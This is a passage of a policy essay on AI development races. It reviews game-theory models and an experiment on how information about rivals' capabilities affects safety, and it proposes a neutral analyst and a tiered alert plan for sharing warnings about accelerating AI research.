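Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

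Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The first case was always the safest. Real developers have some idea of their own capability, so an acceleration warning would move them from knowing only their own toward knowing everyone's.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities become public, the weaker team sees that it is slightly behind and drops all precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger team must then cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, and the risk rises to 70%.

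But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, publishing them lowers the risk from 10% to zero. The weaker team can't catch up even if it skips every precaution, so the leader can take them all.

The table shows the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
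|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Learning about rivals makes things worse in three of the four rows. It helps when the teams are less hostile and the maximum capability is low, meaning that skipping precautions matters a lot in the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information under those conditions and to keep it secret when capability or enmity is higher. Nobody can measure Google's enmity toward OpenAI, so the percentages don't apply to real companies, and only the direction of the effect might.

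### Luck, and the size of the gap

The team with the highest score always wins this race, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They modeled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology and varied how "decisive" the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. In their formula, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 77% of the time if it is 6.

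The result can reverse when luck matters enough that a small lead barely improves the odds. Cutting corners then gains little, and states that know each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own. In the main simulation, which set enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite.

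Whether AI research is decisive in this sense is uncertain. If each speedup makes the next one easier, a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody can close it, and the race would be very decisive. If experiments have to wait for chips, or rivals copy each other's methods within months, a small lead matters much less. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as a technology comes within reach. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the US could forecast the remaining time fairly accurately, and it was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. By that reasoning, a warning at a speedup of 1.5 is safer to share than one at 5, which is a good argument for starting the channel early.

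The paper also illustrates its model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US rapidly built up its arsenal. In 1961, better information showed that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the US had 40. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a genuine demonstration by a close rival, and it also started a race. The US launched its own satellite four months later.

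The researchers chose these cases to fit the theory, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it. But Khrushchev's boast closely resembles an unverified claim of a threefold speedup. An official who heard such a claim about a Chinese lab would be in the Air Force's position, and might urge American developers to go faster because of a wrong number.

A wide gap is not always reassuring. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard will usually hold back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. A bitter rival may instead cut corners and take the risk. The leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. A developer that sent a warning could offer its rivals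 safety methods or tools, although trading them for a delay would raise the same antitrust problems as any agreed slowdown.

### Firms that can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and never see what the others chose. Real companies can change course every month, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* after Amodei's call for pacing. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a steady speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time.

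The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with what it earns. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The model's two cutoffs for danger are then:

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and (1 − g)α = 0.5 × 2 = 1

Here α is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profits, and β is the effect of its rival's progress. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Above 1, pacing lasts and a permanent race doesn't. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

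Information matters most in this middle range. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can race and build a lead before its rival reacts. The lead equals the delay multiplied by 1 − g. METR's finding about Anthropic's mid-July models took almost four months to reach the public, and in this example a four-month delay would give a lead of two months of full-speed progress. As long as the danger never rises past the upper cutoff, pacing survives in the middle range only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in embedded evaluators such as METR, which could reveal a company's progress before it releases a model.

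The model works through deterrence, however. Each firm holds back because it knows its rival would see it racing and race too. A warning that arrived after one firm had already jumped ahead would start the race that the threat was supposed to prevent. A firm that had broken the understanding would be very unlikely to announce it, so an evaluator would have to send the warning.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that can stop but never restart, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If the news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If it travels fast, each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When the firms have moderate trust in each other, somewhat faster news can even make an early stop less likely, because each loses less by waiting for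 confirmation. Much faster news makes early stopping possible again.

An ISAC for speedup would thus have to report when developers slow down as well as when they speed up. A developer that heard only when rivals sped up would have little reason to slow down first. Both of these models have only two firms, though, and assume that each can correctly interpret what it sees. Here, five companies would be comparing estimates of their own speedups, and they might not interpret them correctly.

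### What people do when they fall behind

A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

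The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players took about as many risks at 90% as at 60%, and their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. A later exploratory analysis estimated that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

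The unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, and the players weren't running AI companies. Still, the result suggests a problem with Company A's invented notice, which said that people now reviewed 35% of its agents' code changes, down from 80%. Company A would mean this as a caution, but recipients might conclude from it that they were reviewing too much.

Anthropic has already loosened one commitment because of what competitors were doing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of the company's safety policy promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this promise with more flexible responses. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral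 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That argument is reasonable for one company acting alone, but a company that accepts it will treat a rival's acceleration warning as a reason to keep going. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi endorsed the view that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines" at which it would pause by itself. A warning might still lead to a pause if several recipients could see one another stopping.

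Officials have more options than rivals because they can test every developer's models or propose a law. They could also treat a speedup at an American company as a lead over China and try to protect it. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, so his administration might well do that.

### Whether anyone could enforce a limit on use

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement prohibits using a rival's warning to speed up one's own research, but a breach would be very hard to prove.

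A research manager who has read that a competitor's agents now design experiments without approval can't forget it when she next allocates chips. Suppose a developer moves more staff or chips onto automating research in 40% of quarters without a warning and in 60% of quarters after one. If it does so after a warning, the chance that the warning made the difference is only one in three (20 points out of 60), which is too low for any arbitrator to find a breach.

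The center could keep warnings from the staff who set research schedules, much as NERC keeps E-ISAC's reports from its enforcement staff. But the staff who set schedules are also the ones who could slow the research. A head of safety who read a warning could tighten monitoring without involving them. If she asked them for a delay, she would have to explain why.

A rule about conduct would be easier to enforce than a rule about motives. Each quarter, developers could give an evaluator a sealed plan with the dates of their next training runs and the share of chips they will use for automated research. A developer that opened a warning and then exceeded its plan within 90 days would have to explain why to the evaluator. This would catch crude abuses, but developers could inflate their plans, and a court might see a promise not to exceed them as an agreement to limit output.

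Leaving the method out of the warning would protect the sender more reliably, but learning that some method works would still encourage recipients to look for one.

### A threshold alert from a neutral analyst

A neutral analyst, perhaps an evaluator such as METR, could receive every developer's figures and tell members only that a threshold had been passed.

Each recipient could still learn something about its position by comparing the alert with its own figure. If the alert read "At least one developer has passed a speedup of 2", a developer at 1.9 would learn that it had a close rival, which is the most dangerous news in the race models. A developer at 1.2 would learn that it was well behind, and it might compete less hard or take bigger risks.

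The analyst might be tempted to publish only calming news, such as a wide gap between the leader and the rest. But once members understood this habit, they would infer from silence that the race was close. The analyst would therefore need a fixed rule for issuing alerts and would have to follow it even when expecting a bad reaction.

A better alert would cover safeguards as well as speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats danger as depending on how far capability has moved ahead of safety, so a fast developer with good oversight may be less dangerous than a slower one without it. The analyst could issue an alert when a developer's speedup exceeded 2x and people were reviewing less than half of its agents' code changes. Recipients would learn what to check in their own companies and much less about which developer was ahead. They would also have to trust the analyst's judgment, because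 they couldn't compare the underlying figures with their own.

With a developer's consent, the same analyst could confirm to the others that it had delayed a training run, which is the confirmation that firms in *Racing to Ruin* wait for. This would work only if the analyst had access to information inside the companies, since confirmation based on a press release would be no more believable than any other announcement.

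### Alert levels and safety frameworks

ISACs already have parts of a response system, such as FS-ISAC's threat levels and crisis calls. A threat level doesn't require a bank to act, which is acceptable because a bank that tightens its defenses protects itself. In the electricity industry, NERC can go further and require utilities to report their progress on a fix. A developer that slowed down would be protecting everyone at its own expense, so an advisory level alone would probably change little. A reporting requirement like NERC's would at least show which developers had acted.

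Developers' safety frameworks do a better job of covering what happens inside one company. In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating progress, and gave more detail on the safeguards each would require. These thresholds, like Google DeepMind's, depend on a company's own models and mostly call for safeguards.

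The frameworks contain much less guidance on responding to someone else's speedup, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### What a response plan would need

Companies would have to agree on a response plan before any of them had a speedup to report, because afterwards each would know which definition favored it. The plan would need to specify the triggers, the people who decide, and the rule for telling outsiders. The hypothetical plan below assumes five developers and a neutral analyst.

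| Level | Trigger | What each developer must do | Who decides | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A developer's speedup passes 1.5 | Send the analyst its own current figure within 14 days | Head of safety | The five developers |
| Elevated | A speedup passes 2, or people review less than half of a developer's agents' code changes | Check human review and security, and report any changes within 7 days | A named executive, with a deputy | One government office the same day, and the public within 30 days |
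| Severe | A speedup passes 3 | Decide within 72 hours whether to delay its next training run, and tell the analyst | Chief executive, who informs the board | The government the same day, and the public within 7 days |

Company A's notice, with a speedup of 2.4 and people reviewing 35% of code changes, would trigger the Elevated level. Its forecast of a speedup of 3 by March would give the other chief executives several months, instead of three days, to think about the decision they would face at the Severe level.

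Naming the decision-makers would let the analyst send a warning marked RED directly to the people who can act on it. At the Severe level, each chief executive would decide alone whether to pause, which is easier to defend legally than a joint promise to stop but formally weaker. If the analyst quickly told each developer what the others had decided, a company willing to pause would soon learn whether it was pausing alone.

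The deadlines for telling the government and the public should run automatically, so that no company could delay them. The warning might leak, so the analyst should have a short public statement ready for each level. The government office would need its own written plan, including a commitment not to act against only the sender. Without that commitment, the first developer to pass a threshold would have the strongest reason to dispute the measurement.

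The developers could test most of this with a fictional notice. A drill would show whether the named executives could be reached, whether replies arrived within 7 days, and how many companies decided to do nothing.
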